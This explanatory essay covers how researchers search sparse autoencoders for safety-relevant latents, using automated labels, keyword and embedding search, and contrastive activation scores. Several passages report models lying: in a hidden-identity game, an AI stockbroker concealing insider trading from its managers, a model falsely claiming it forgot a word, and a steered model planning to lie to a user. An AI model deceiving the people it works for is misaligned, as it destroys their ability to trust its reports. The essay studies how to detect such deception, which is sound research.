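# Finding the safety-relevant latents in a sparse autoencoder with millions of them

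## What is being searched, and what counts as a find

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a large language model, to break that activity into parts, called latents, that a person can interpret. A large SAE has millions of latents, and some may be related to worrying behaviour in AI systems, such as lying to users, complying with requests they should refuse, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or noticing that they are being tested. Training produces latents that are numbered but not named, so nothing in the SAE identifies the few that are relevant to safety.

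Activations are the numbers a model computes on its way from input to output. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the channel that connects these layers, called the residual stream. For each token, the stream starts as an embedding, the vector with which the token enters the model. Each layer then adds its output to this vector for later layers to use. In large models the vector can have tens of thousands of entries.

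Single entries of the vector are poor units to study. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that connect to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no special reason to expect any one axis to be meaningful. Single neurons inside the layers are little better, because they tend to respond to many unrelated concepts. SAE research therefore starts from two hypotheses. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The second, superposition, is that a model represents far more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions.

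### How an SAE works

The best-known large example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. Their SAE has two layers. The encoder takes the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token and computes an activation for each latent $i$:

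$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a learned vector of weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents that are active:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$F$ is the number of latents, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers can artificially strengthen a latent by adding more of $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the model's residual stream.

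Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty on the latent activations, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$, the length of the decoder direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

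A small example shows why this produces sparse codes. Suppose a two-dimensional space has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the model's activation is (3, 4). The two latents along the axes can rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The diagonal latent can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If that combination recurs in the data, training favours giving it its own latent. L1 training also systematically underestimates activations, which is a known defect. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the diagonal latent's activation is 4.5 rather than 5, because the last half unit would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error.

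Partly for that reason, the training method has changed. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), an open release from Google covering its Gemma 3 models, uses a learned threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate. Other groups keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. Both approaches keep the encoder, the decoder and the dictionary of directions. Many papers call the units "features", but *Gemma Scope 2* uses "latents" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts the model is supposed to represent. This distinction matters a good deal when searching for safety-relevant latents.

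### Too many to read

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. For the largest that is less than a thousandth of one per cent. Many latents were never active at all: the researchers counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, and by that measure roughly 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest were dead. (A latent for something rarer than one token in ten million would probably count as dead too.)

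These figures are from 2024, for a model that Anthropic has long since replaced, and the training methods are also old. But newer dictionaries still reach the same order of magnitude. Gemma Scope 2 offers dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time, and OpenAI researchers have searched a GPT-4o dictionary with 2.1 million latents.

The largest Claude dictionary has about 11.7 million latents, excluding the 65% that are dead. Reading them all at one minute each would take some 196,000 hours, which is a little over 22 years of nonstop reading, or 98 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. Even the smallest dictionary would take nearly two years of nonstop reading.

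A minute is also optimistic. One latent in the smallest dictionary was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. Templeton and colleagues tested it on several other kinds of input before concluding that it responded to errors in code. It was active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, divisions by zero and invalid inputs, but not on typos in ordinary English. Even reading every latent would not give a complete account of the model, because the dictionary covers a single layer, leaves up to 35% of the variance in that layer's activations unexplained, and has no dedicated latent for some concepts.

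### Three things "a deception latent" can mean

*Scaling Monosemanticity* calls latents safety-relevant when they are "plausibly connected" to ways in which AI systems may cause harm. This definition is a reasonable start, but it is loose. For example, a researcher who reports a deception latent may mean that it is relevant by topic, because it activates on text about deception, such as a novel about a swindler. The latent may instead be relevant by behaviour, because it activates when the model itself deceives somebody, or by effect, because changing its activation changes whether the model deceives. A latent can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

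Before the large dictionaries existed, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) that features could be properties of the input, intermediate representations of knowledge, or actions, like motor neurons in an animal. They gave machinery to "deliberately lie" as the most obvious thing to look for. That machinery would presumably have to include something closer to an action than a latent for stories about liars, which describes an input.

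Relevance by topic is the easiest kind to establish, because researchers learn what a latent is about by looking at the texts that activate it most. For the Claude dictionaries, those texts came from two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, and included none of the chat-formatted data on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. A latent's name can be more alarming than its examples. The top examples for a latent the researchers called "treacherous turns" include a complaint about companies that introduce advertising once their platform dominates a market. The examples for "biding time / hiding strength" are largely film dialogue about revenge. Both latents clearly have something to do with betrayal or concealment, but neither set of examples shows Claude betraying or concealing anything.

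Judging a latent's relevance by behaviour requires observing the model while it misbehaves. Templeton and colleagues used a prompt that asks Claude to forget a word. Claude cannot do this, but by default it claims that it has. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was among those active immediately before the untrue answer. When the researchers forced that latent to twice its maximum observed activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. This is an unusual deception latent because strengthening it made the answer honest, and a search for "deception" among the labels would have missed it.

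The same researchers give a more straightforward example of relevance by effect. When they set a latent for secrecy and discreetness to five times its maximum activation, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. It is less clear whether ordinary lies involve this latent, because interesting results typically required activations outside the range that occurs naturally.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, argues that a latent may predict a behaviour, help to steer it, or mediate it in the unmodified model, and that each claim needs its own test. The survey cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the model's answer through a route that had been unused until the researchers intervened, so the successful edit did not identify the natural mechanism.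 An intervention can also miss a latent that the model does use. If a model has two routes to the same output, switching off a latent on one of them may change nothing. Relevance by effect therefore covers a weaker claim, that a latent can cause the behaviour, and a stronger one, that it normally does.

The distinction between the three kinds of relevance matters because there is some evidence that, for deception, they don't usually go together. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game of hidden identities so that a model is secretly assigned to lead the villainous side, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Telling the truth probably loses the game. All 38 models they tried lied at least once. They then looked at the SAE latents of a Gemma model during such lies. Latents automatically labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and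 manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with more than 100 latents whose labels related to deception. The model still lied when they turned these latents down as far as the software allowed, and also when they turned them up. By contrast, a latent labeled for bananas had the effect its label suggested, and the researchers could use it to keep bananas out of the text.

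The researchers call their findings preliminary, and some models played as few as two games. The steering also has the weakness just described, because a lie with several routes behind it could survive the loss of any one latent. The result also concerns only latents picked by label, so other latents in the same dictionaries, with dull or misleading labels, could track the lying quite well. But it does undermine the assumption that a latent labelled "deception" will indicate when the model deceives.

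Templeton and colleagues had warned against a similar leap in 2024. They distinguished knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and lying in the real world, and wrote that the mere existence of safety-relevant latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Human writing includes many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so it would be strange if a model trained on a broad sample of it had no way to represent them. Even in the model's own conversations, a latent for dangerous AI might activate for an innocent reason, such as the model explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. Templeton and colleagues thought the better question was when such latents activate. They also said that they had not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety, only that many might be.

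### Four ways to search, and a worry about all of them

Since nobody can read the whole dictionary, researchers use some combination of four routes to a list of candidates.

- Labels: a language model writes a short description of each latent, and the researcher searches the descriptions.
- Contrasts: the researcher compares activations on texts with and without the behaviour, or in two versions of the model, and ranks latents by the difference.
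- Attribution: the researcher picks an output, such as the first word of a refusal, and uses gradients to estimate how much each active latent contributed to it.
- Steering: the researcher strengthens or weakens many candidates in turn and grades the resulting text for the behaviour.

For every route, the researcher must first supply a search term, a set of prompts, an output to explain or a standard for grading. This fits poorly with one of the main reasons for training an SAE, which is that the training is unsupervised and nobody tells the network which concepts to find. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts the researcher "need not know" beforehand, and that simpler methods often beat them at detecting or steering with a concept named in advance.

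Templeton and colleagues illustrate the danger of naming concepts too early with a model trained on the board game Othello. The model represented whether the piece on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas researchers had assumed it would represent whether the piece was black or white. Templeton and colleagues point out that dictionary learning would not have required this assumption.

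But they also write that finding the relevant latents for an application takes only "one or a few well-chosen prompts", and somebody has to choose them. In the forgetting experiment, the researchers picked the prompt because they already knew it made the model say something untrue. They were already looking for deception, but they had not predicted that they would find a latent for inner conflict there. The question for each of the four routes is how much the researcher's hypothesis determines the result, and how much room is left for finding something unexpected.

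## Searching the labels that a language model has written

The quickest way to look for a deception latent is to search for "deception" in the labels that a language model has written. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, provides these labels for the latents in many open dictionaries, and a researcher can search them in seconds without running the model being studied. The search can only match the text of the labels, so its value depends on how the labelling model wrote them.

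### How a latent gets its label

OpenAI researchers introduced the usual labeling method in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, and other groups adapted it to SAEs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe an open-source version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they selected 40 snippets of 32 tokens, highlighted the activating tokens, included the activation strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description of the pattern.

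The choice of snippets affects the label. A labelling model given only the strongest examples tends to write a concise label that doesn't fit the weaker ones. Given a sample from the whole range, it writes a label that covers more cases but can be too vague to be useful. Snippet length also matters. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to do badly on latents that depend on long stretches of text. Latents for lying may well be among these, because the text that makes a statement a lie often appears hundreds of words earlier.

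A fluent description can still be wrong, so researchers score each label by whether another model can use it to predict where the latent is active. EleutherAI, the research group that developed this pipeline, gave an example in July 2024. Suppose a latent is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, because it also fits many texts that leave the latent inactive. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it leaves out half of the pattern. The main scoring methods test for these faults in different ways:

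- Simulation: the scoring model predicts the latent's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.
- Detection: the scoring model reads whole snippets and picks out those that should activate the latent.
- Fuzzing: the scoring model sees snippets with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the right tokens are highlighted.
- Surprisal: the score measures whether the label makes activating texts easier for a language model to predict, compared with other texts.
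- Embedding: a small model turns the label and the snippets into vectors, and the score measures whether the activating snippets are closer to the label than the others.
- Intervention: the researchers strengthen the latent while the model writes, and measure whether the resulting text makes the label easier to guess.

Intervention scoring is the only method that tests what a latent does to the output, since all the others test when it is active. The older describe-and-predict test is still used to compare dictionaries. For example, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which proposes a new kind of SAE encoder, reports the share of latents that pass the test.

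A label can score well and still fit many contexts that don't activate its latent. According to Paulo and colleagues, a latent is typically active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose one is active in 1 context in 10,000, and its label fits all of those contexts but also 1% of the others. EleutherAI's detection test used 20 random non-activating snippets per latent. About four times in five, the label would fit none of the 20, so it would usually get a perfect score. Yet in a million contexts, the label would fit 100 that activate the latent and about 10,000 that don't. When EleutherAI instead asked a model to write new texts from the labels, the texts for many labels failed to activate the latent.

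Cost used to be a serious obstacle to labelling latents. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Much of the saving came from scoring the labels by detection or fuzzing instead of simulation, which cost nearly 40 times as much. In 2025 Paulo and colleagues gave a lower figure of $200 per million latents, which covers writing the labels but not scoring them. At that rate, writing labels for the 11.7 million live latents in the largest Claude dictionary would cost about $2,340.

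The quality of the labels is the harder problem. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, found that Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability. They filtered the labels, then used them to train Gemma 3 models to label a latent from its decoder direction alone, with no example texts. For new latents that had passed the same filter, their best model agreed with the Neuronpedia label 52% of the time. This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, but some of the disagreements are informative. Neuronpedia labelled one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new model labelled it "forever", the word on which the latent consistently activated most strongly. A latent for the word "lie" could presumably get the label "deception" in the same way.

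### Keywords and embeddings

A keyword search returns every label that contains a given word. To find deception latents in a Gemma dictionary, DeLeeuw and colleagues used words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". None of these would match a label like "feigned ignorance".

An embedding search reduces this problem. An embedding model converts the query and each label into vectors, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{l}_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search then ranks the labels by cosine similarity:

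$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{l}_i) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{l}_i}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{l}_i \rVert}$$

In this kind of search, "feigned ignorance" would probably rank high for "deception", but so might "exposing a fraud", which is about the opposite activity. The ranking also has no natural cutoff, and there will be a top result even if the dictionary has no suitable latent. Neither kind of search can make up for a label that omits the relevant pattern.

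### A systematic search on four safety topics

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, first tested which latents respond to a safety topic, and labelled only those. They worked with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and four topics: pornography, politics, violence and terror. A language model rewrote queries on these topics to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. An insult, for example, became "What is the problem with your behavior?" This gave 10,000 pairs of original and rewritten queries.

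The researchers also used the pairs to decide which SAE to search. For each latent $k$ and $n$ pairs on a topic, they calculated

$$\mathrm{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{C,i}\,(1 - Q_{D,i})$$

where $Q_{C,i}$ is 1 if the latent is active on the original query and 0 otherwise, and $Q_{D,i}$ is the same for the rewritten one. The result is the share of pairs in which the latent is active on the original only. They trained several SAEs on one layer, each keeping a different number K of active latents, and counted the latents for which this share exceeded a quarter. These are the results for SAEs trained on the output of the layer's feed-forward part:

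| K | Reconstruction error | Latents above one quarter | Safety latents in the final database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with the most accurate reconstruction yielded no safety latents. This result is a good reason not to choose an SAE by reconstruction error alone. It is weaker evidence for the new measure, because the final database also depended on a filter that used the same kind of pairs, so some agreement between the measure and the database was likely.

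A latent passed that filter if more than 75% of the queries that activated it were originals rather than rewrites, and if it was active on more than 20% of the originals for some category. For example, a latent active on 30 of 100 originals and 6 of their rewrites would pass, because 83% of the queries that activated it were originals and it was active on 30% of the originals. One active on 80 originals and 60 rewrites would fail, because only 57% of the queries that activated it were originals. The 20% threshold is low because a useful latent may cover only one part of a topic.

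A reasoning model then wrote labels for the remaining latents. About 80% of DeepSeek-R1's labels reached a correlation above 0.2 in simulation, compared with 43% of QwQ-32B's, though 0.2 is a modest standard. For scoring, Weng and colleagues split each text into eight segments and asked a model whether each segment would activate the latent, instead of asking for a number at every token. This cut the text that the scoring model had to generate by about 55%, and the scores still correlated at 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method. The finished database has 1,758 safety-related latents.

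Safe-SAIL is much more thorough than a keyword search, but its results depend even more on the researchers' choice of topics. They chose the four topics in advance and trained the SAEs on conversations about them. The database does not cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, though the researchers list this as a possible extension. The latents are also relevant mainly because of their topic. For example, three of them were active on the addresses of many pornographic websites but barely active on the address of OnlyFans, even though the model reliably described OnlyFans as an adult site. Weng and colleagues steered with only a small subset of the latents, so it is unclear how many affect the model's behaviour.

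### Deception latents during actual lies

The hidden-identity game of DeLeeuw and colleagues shows what can go wrong when the target is the model's own behaviour. A secrecy latent was active during the lies, but the deception latents mostly were not, and steering failed. The details of the game help to explain these results.

The prompt gives the model a record of five rounds and asks it for a speech in the sixth. The model plays the Fascist Leader, who is standing for president, and its side wins at once if the others elect it. Two players have just asked which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the next president can pardon offenders. The model has to admit its party, claim the other one, or dodge the question. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs lied at least once, so the political vocabulary wasn't essential to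 the lying. Some models lied much less than others, such as Grok 3, which lied in 2 of 10 games.

The prompt also begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win. Lying in this game is therefore close to following instructions, so it is weak evidence about whether models deceive people unprompted. The latents' inactivity still matters, because a deception detector ought to respond to a lie told on request. The same latents were also mostly inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier study, in which an AI stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers.

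The steering results had three exceptions. Turning three latents down to the minimum together occasionally prevented the lie but severely damaged the text. Turning up the latent labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model admit guilt in language that resembled a public apology. Turning up the one labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise had not. Only the second of these labels suggests deception, and it describes the victims. Someone searching the labels for "honesty" would not have picked the one about articles and linking words.

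Wrong labels could explain some of these results, but the labelling model is unlikely to have made unrelated mistakes about nearly all of the more than 100 latents that the researchers picked by hand, especially since the banana latent worked as expected.

I find it more plausible that many of the labels are accurate, but describe text about lying.

"I am a Liberal" reads the same whether it is true or false, and only the role assigned earlier in the prompt determines whether it is a lie. The speech itself contains nothing that would activate a latent for accusations, scandals or stories about cheats. The secrecy latent may also be responding to subject matter rather than to lying, because the whole game is about hidden roles. A useful control would be the same game with the model as an honest Liberal. If the secrecy latent were just as active, it would be responding to the setting rather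 than the lie.

The steering may also have failed because no single latent controls the lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception detectors trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors trained on its SAE latents, and found no clear overall improvement from using the latents. The latents did preserve the existing signal, so the dictionary as a whole seems to contain information about deception even if the latents with obvious labels do not. The comparison doesn't show whether that signal is in a few latents without obvious labels or spread over many. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) avoids labels and looks for the latents whose average activation changes most between truthful and deceptive instructions.

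DeLeeuw and colleagues tried a similar ranking on insider trading. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts, sorted the responses by whether the model made the illegal trade, and ranked latents by the difference in average activation between trades and refusals. The top four had labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The researchers suggest that these latents capture ethical decision-making. A simpler reading is that they reflect trading vocabulary, which probably differs between a response that places an order and one that refuses. The ranking did separate the two groups, but the labels are little evidence that it found anything about dishonesty.

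With samples this small, none of these results rules out a latent that does track lying.

### When the label and the effect differ

Even a label that fits the latent's examples may be a poor guide to what the latent does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Its strongest examples often begin with the model explaining that it has no personal thoughts or emotions. The researchers steered with this latent at several strengths while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?"

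Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Strengthening the latent reduced this to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at double that strength, as the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher. If the latent produced disclaimers, strengthening it should have kept the percentage high. But 84 of the 96 answers at the moderate strength were heavily repetitive, so much of that text was damaged.

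Weakening a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and fluency did not drop. The label predicts the fall in disclaimers but not the use of "we", so it seems incomplete rather than wrong.

The Qwen label was also unstable. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave four of the latent's top unsteered answers to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, both runs produced labels about introspective reflection. Neither label mentioned disclaimers, although half the answers opened with one. A keyword search for "disclaimer" would find this latent under its original label but miss it under either new label.

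It is unknown how often a latent's label fails to match its effect. The researchers screened 50 Qwen latents and found no further convincing mismatch, but steering strongly enough to change the model's style also made its text repetitive, so they give no estimate. They also took their labels from the models' own answers, whereas labels usually come from a broad collection of texts.

An obvious response is to label latents by their effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways of doing this. One multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary:

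$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The latent most directly promotes the tokens with the highest entries in $\mathbf{w}$ and suppresses those with the lowest. The other method strengthens the latent on 32 random prompts and records which token scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a label.

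Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a latent's effect on a model's output. They steered a model with the labeled latent and, separately, with two random ones, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For Gemma 2 latents in the residual stream, ordinary labels scored 49%, while the two kinds of output-based label scored 56% and 55%. Ordinary labels better predicted which texts activate a latent, and labels that combined input and output information generally did best on both tests.

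Combining a latent's input-based and output-based labels can reveal something that neither contains. One latent was active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promoted words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". EleutherAI found a latent that was active on assorted function words and punctuation, and whose top promoted tokens were "her", "she" and "herself". Attribution work found a latent labelled "provocative" whose label also did not suggest its effect. In a sample of 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged the input-based and output-based labels similar in 41 cases and unrelated in 13. In the rest, the output-based label was more general or added a different aspect.

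Output-based labels can also cover latents that have no example texts. The researchers took 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens associated with them. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the activated latents responded to an artificial prompt of two tokens, so it is unclear how many matter in ordinary use.

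This approach probably suits some safety-relevant behaviours better than others. Refusals use typical words, such as "sorry", so a latent that promotes them should be easy to recognize. But a latent that helped the model to lie in the game might simply promote the word "Liberal", because lies have no typical vocabulary. Another difficulty is that a latent's effect can change with the strength of the steering, as the steering-grid results show. Still, a latent's output effect is a better basis than its examples for choosing which latent to steer.

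### Getting more from a label search

It helps to write the list of queries before seeing any results, because the first few hits tend to narrow one's idea of what to look for. The list should include the behaviour's technical name, synonyms and everyday wording ("pretending", "cover story", "not telling the whole truth"). It should also include the opposite behaviour, and states or situations that might accompany the original one. For lying, that means honesty, confession, guilt, secrecy, reassurance and, given the Claude example, inner conflict. Keyword and embedding searches miss different latents, so it is worth running both, and searching output-based labels too if the dictionary has them.

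The next step is to read the raw examples for each candidate, both the strongest activations and weak ones. The label "deception" could refer to lies by a character in a novel, a politician in a news report or the model itself, and the examples usually show which. They also show where in the text the latent is active. A latent that is active only on the word "lied" is probably responding to the word, so one that is active just before an untrue answer deserves more attention.

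A few hand-written texts can then distinguish latents that respond to the topic from those that respond to the behaviour. For deception, one could use an encyclopedia entry on fraud, a conversation in which the model lies without using any word for lying, and the same conversation with the facts changed so that the model's answer is true. A latent that is active only on the encyclopedia entry is little use for detecting lies. A latent that is active on the false answer but inactive on the same answer when it is true is a much better candidate, even if its label is about something else.

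## Comparing activations on contrasting sets of prompts

A researcher can find candidate latents without using labels by running the model on texts that show the behaviour (positives) and texts that do not (negatives), then ranking the latents by how differently they activate on the two sets. A latent for lying can rank high even if its label describes something else. But the ranking reflects every difference between the two sets. Lies and honest answers usually also differ in topic, wording, length or format, and latents for any of these can rank highest.

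### From one prompt to matched sets

The simplest version uses one prompt and one token. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the latents most active on the last word. The top latent was for the bridge itself. The next three were for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", and the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges. The fifth was for famous landmarks. On other prompts, latents for syntax and punctuation often came first.

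To remove such latents, the researchers wrote several prompts that had only the concept in common, then kept the latents that were active on every prompt. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. They often added negative prompts too, and dropped any latent that was active on those. Negative prompts mattered most for images, because some latents were active on almost any picture. After the researchers excluded latents active on an image of Taylor Swift, the top latents for an image of the Golden Gate Bridge were about the bridge, San Francisco and landmarks.

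Filters like these work for a handful of prompts but become too strict with more, because a latent that is active on 90% of relevant texts has only a 35% chance of being active on ten out of ten. For larger sets, researchers rank the latents by a score instead.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked latents against two sets of negatives at once. They were looking for latents behind the philosophical vocabulary that small models use when someone asks what fascinates them. Their positives (set A) were 1,633 Qwen answers containing at least one of eight words for mental or philosophical categories. Set B was 367 answers to the same questions without those words, and set C was 1,994 answers to practical requests, such as recipes. For each latent $i$, they took the difference in average activation between sets A and B, $D_i^{AB}$, and between sets A and C, $D_i^{AC}$. The score was

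$$s_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_i^{AB} - \mu^{AB}}{\sigma^{AB}} + \frac{D_i^{AC} - \mu^{AC}}{\sigma^{AC}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each difference over all latents, so that the two comparisons count equally. A latent for personal questions in general would do well against the recipes but poorly against set B. However, the researchers had defined the positives by a list of words, so latents for those words were almost bound to rank high.

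### Which tokens to count

An SAE gives each latent an activation at every token, but the ranking requires one number per latent for each text. The usual choices are the mean and the maximum. Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 on a single token of a 200-token answer and 0 on the rest, while another has an activation of 0.5 on every token. The mean ranks the second latent higher (0.5 against 0.05), while the maximum ranks the first higher (10 against 0.5).

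The maximum suits brief events, such as the moment a model commits to a lie. But a single word can decide the score, and the maximum tends to rise with the length of the text, because a longer text has more chances to activate the latent. In a 2024 experiment published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, classifiers using each latent's maximum activation did about as well on synthetic texts as classifiers using raw activations, or perhaps slightly better. The training data for the SAE in that experiment included extra biology text, so the result may not hold for other SAEs.

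The researcher also has to decide which tokens to include in the average. The special token that starts every text should be left out, because several latents are usually very active on it. A researcher studying how the model behaves should normally leave out the user's prompt too, but keep the last few tokens before the answer. In the forgetting experiment, Claude's inner-conflict latent was active immediately before the untrue answer, so an average over the answer alone could have missed it.

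### Scoring the difference

The simplest score is a latent's mean activation on the positives, $\bar{a}_i^{+}$, minus its mean activation on the negatives, $\bar{a}_i^{-}$. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) used this score in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* to pick latents for medical, financial and legal topics. They first excluded latents active on fewer than 20 of their general reference prompts, because averages for such rare latents are unreliable. That rule would be a mistake in a safety search, since a latent specific to lying should rarely be active on Wikipedia text.

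The difference in means favours latents that happen to have large activations. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the latent varies within the two sets:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The choice between these two scores can change which latent wins, as in this invented example:

| Latent | Mean on lies | Mean on honest answers | Pooled deviation | Difference | Cohen's d |
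|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Suppose that latent B detects only the word "honestly". Its activation is about 1 wherever the word appears, and the word appears in nine out of ten lies but only one out of ten honest answers. Cohen's d is higher when activations vary less within each set, so it can rank B above latent A, which might be a broader latent that is very active on some lies and barely active on others. Going back to the difference in means would put A first, but only because A has larger activations. A better remedy is to collect honest answers in which "honestly" is as common as it is in the lies. B's difference would then fall to about zero, while A's would remain if A responds to something other than the word.

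A third score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive activates the latent more than a randomly chosen negative does, with ties counting half. For latent B, 81% of random pairs have the word in the lie only. Another 18% are ties, because both texts have the word or neither does, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The AUC doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, but it can be low for useful narrow latents. A latent that was active in 30% of lies and in no honest answers would be an excellent find, but its AUC would be only 0.65.

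Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses a score that treats narrow latents better. It measures how much information the latent gives about which set a sample came from, looking only at whether the latent is active:

$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p^{+} + p^{-}}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p^{+}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p^{-})$$

Here $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the shares of positives and negatives on which the latent is active, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The latent active on 30% of lies and no honest answers scores 0.17 bits. A latent active on 80% of lies and 50% of honest answers has the same gap of 30 percentage points but scores only 0.07 bits.

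All these scores rate latents one at a time. A sparse linear classifier combines them, learning a weight for each latent so that the weighted sum of activations predicts which set a text belongs to. An L1 penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the latents with nonzero weights become the candidates. Templeton and colleagues found their latent for insecure code by training a linear classifier on a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs. This approach can find latents that are useful only in combination, but when two latents carry nearly the same information, it may drop either one. It can also fit noise. With a million latents and a few hundred texts, some set of weights will probably separate the two sets perfectly even if the researcher assigns texts to them at random, so only accuracy on texts left out of training is meaningful.

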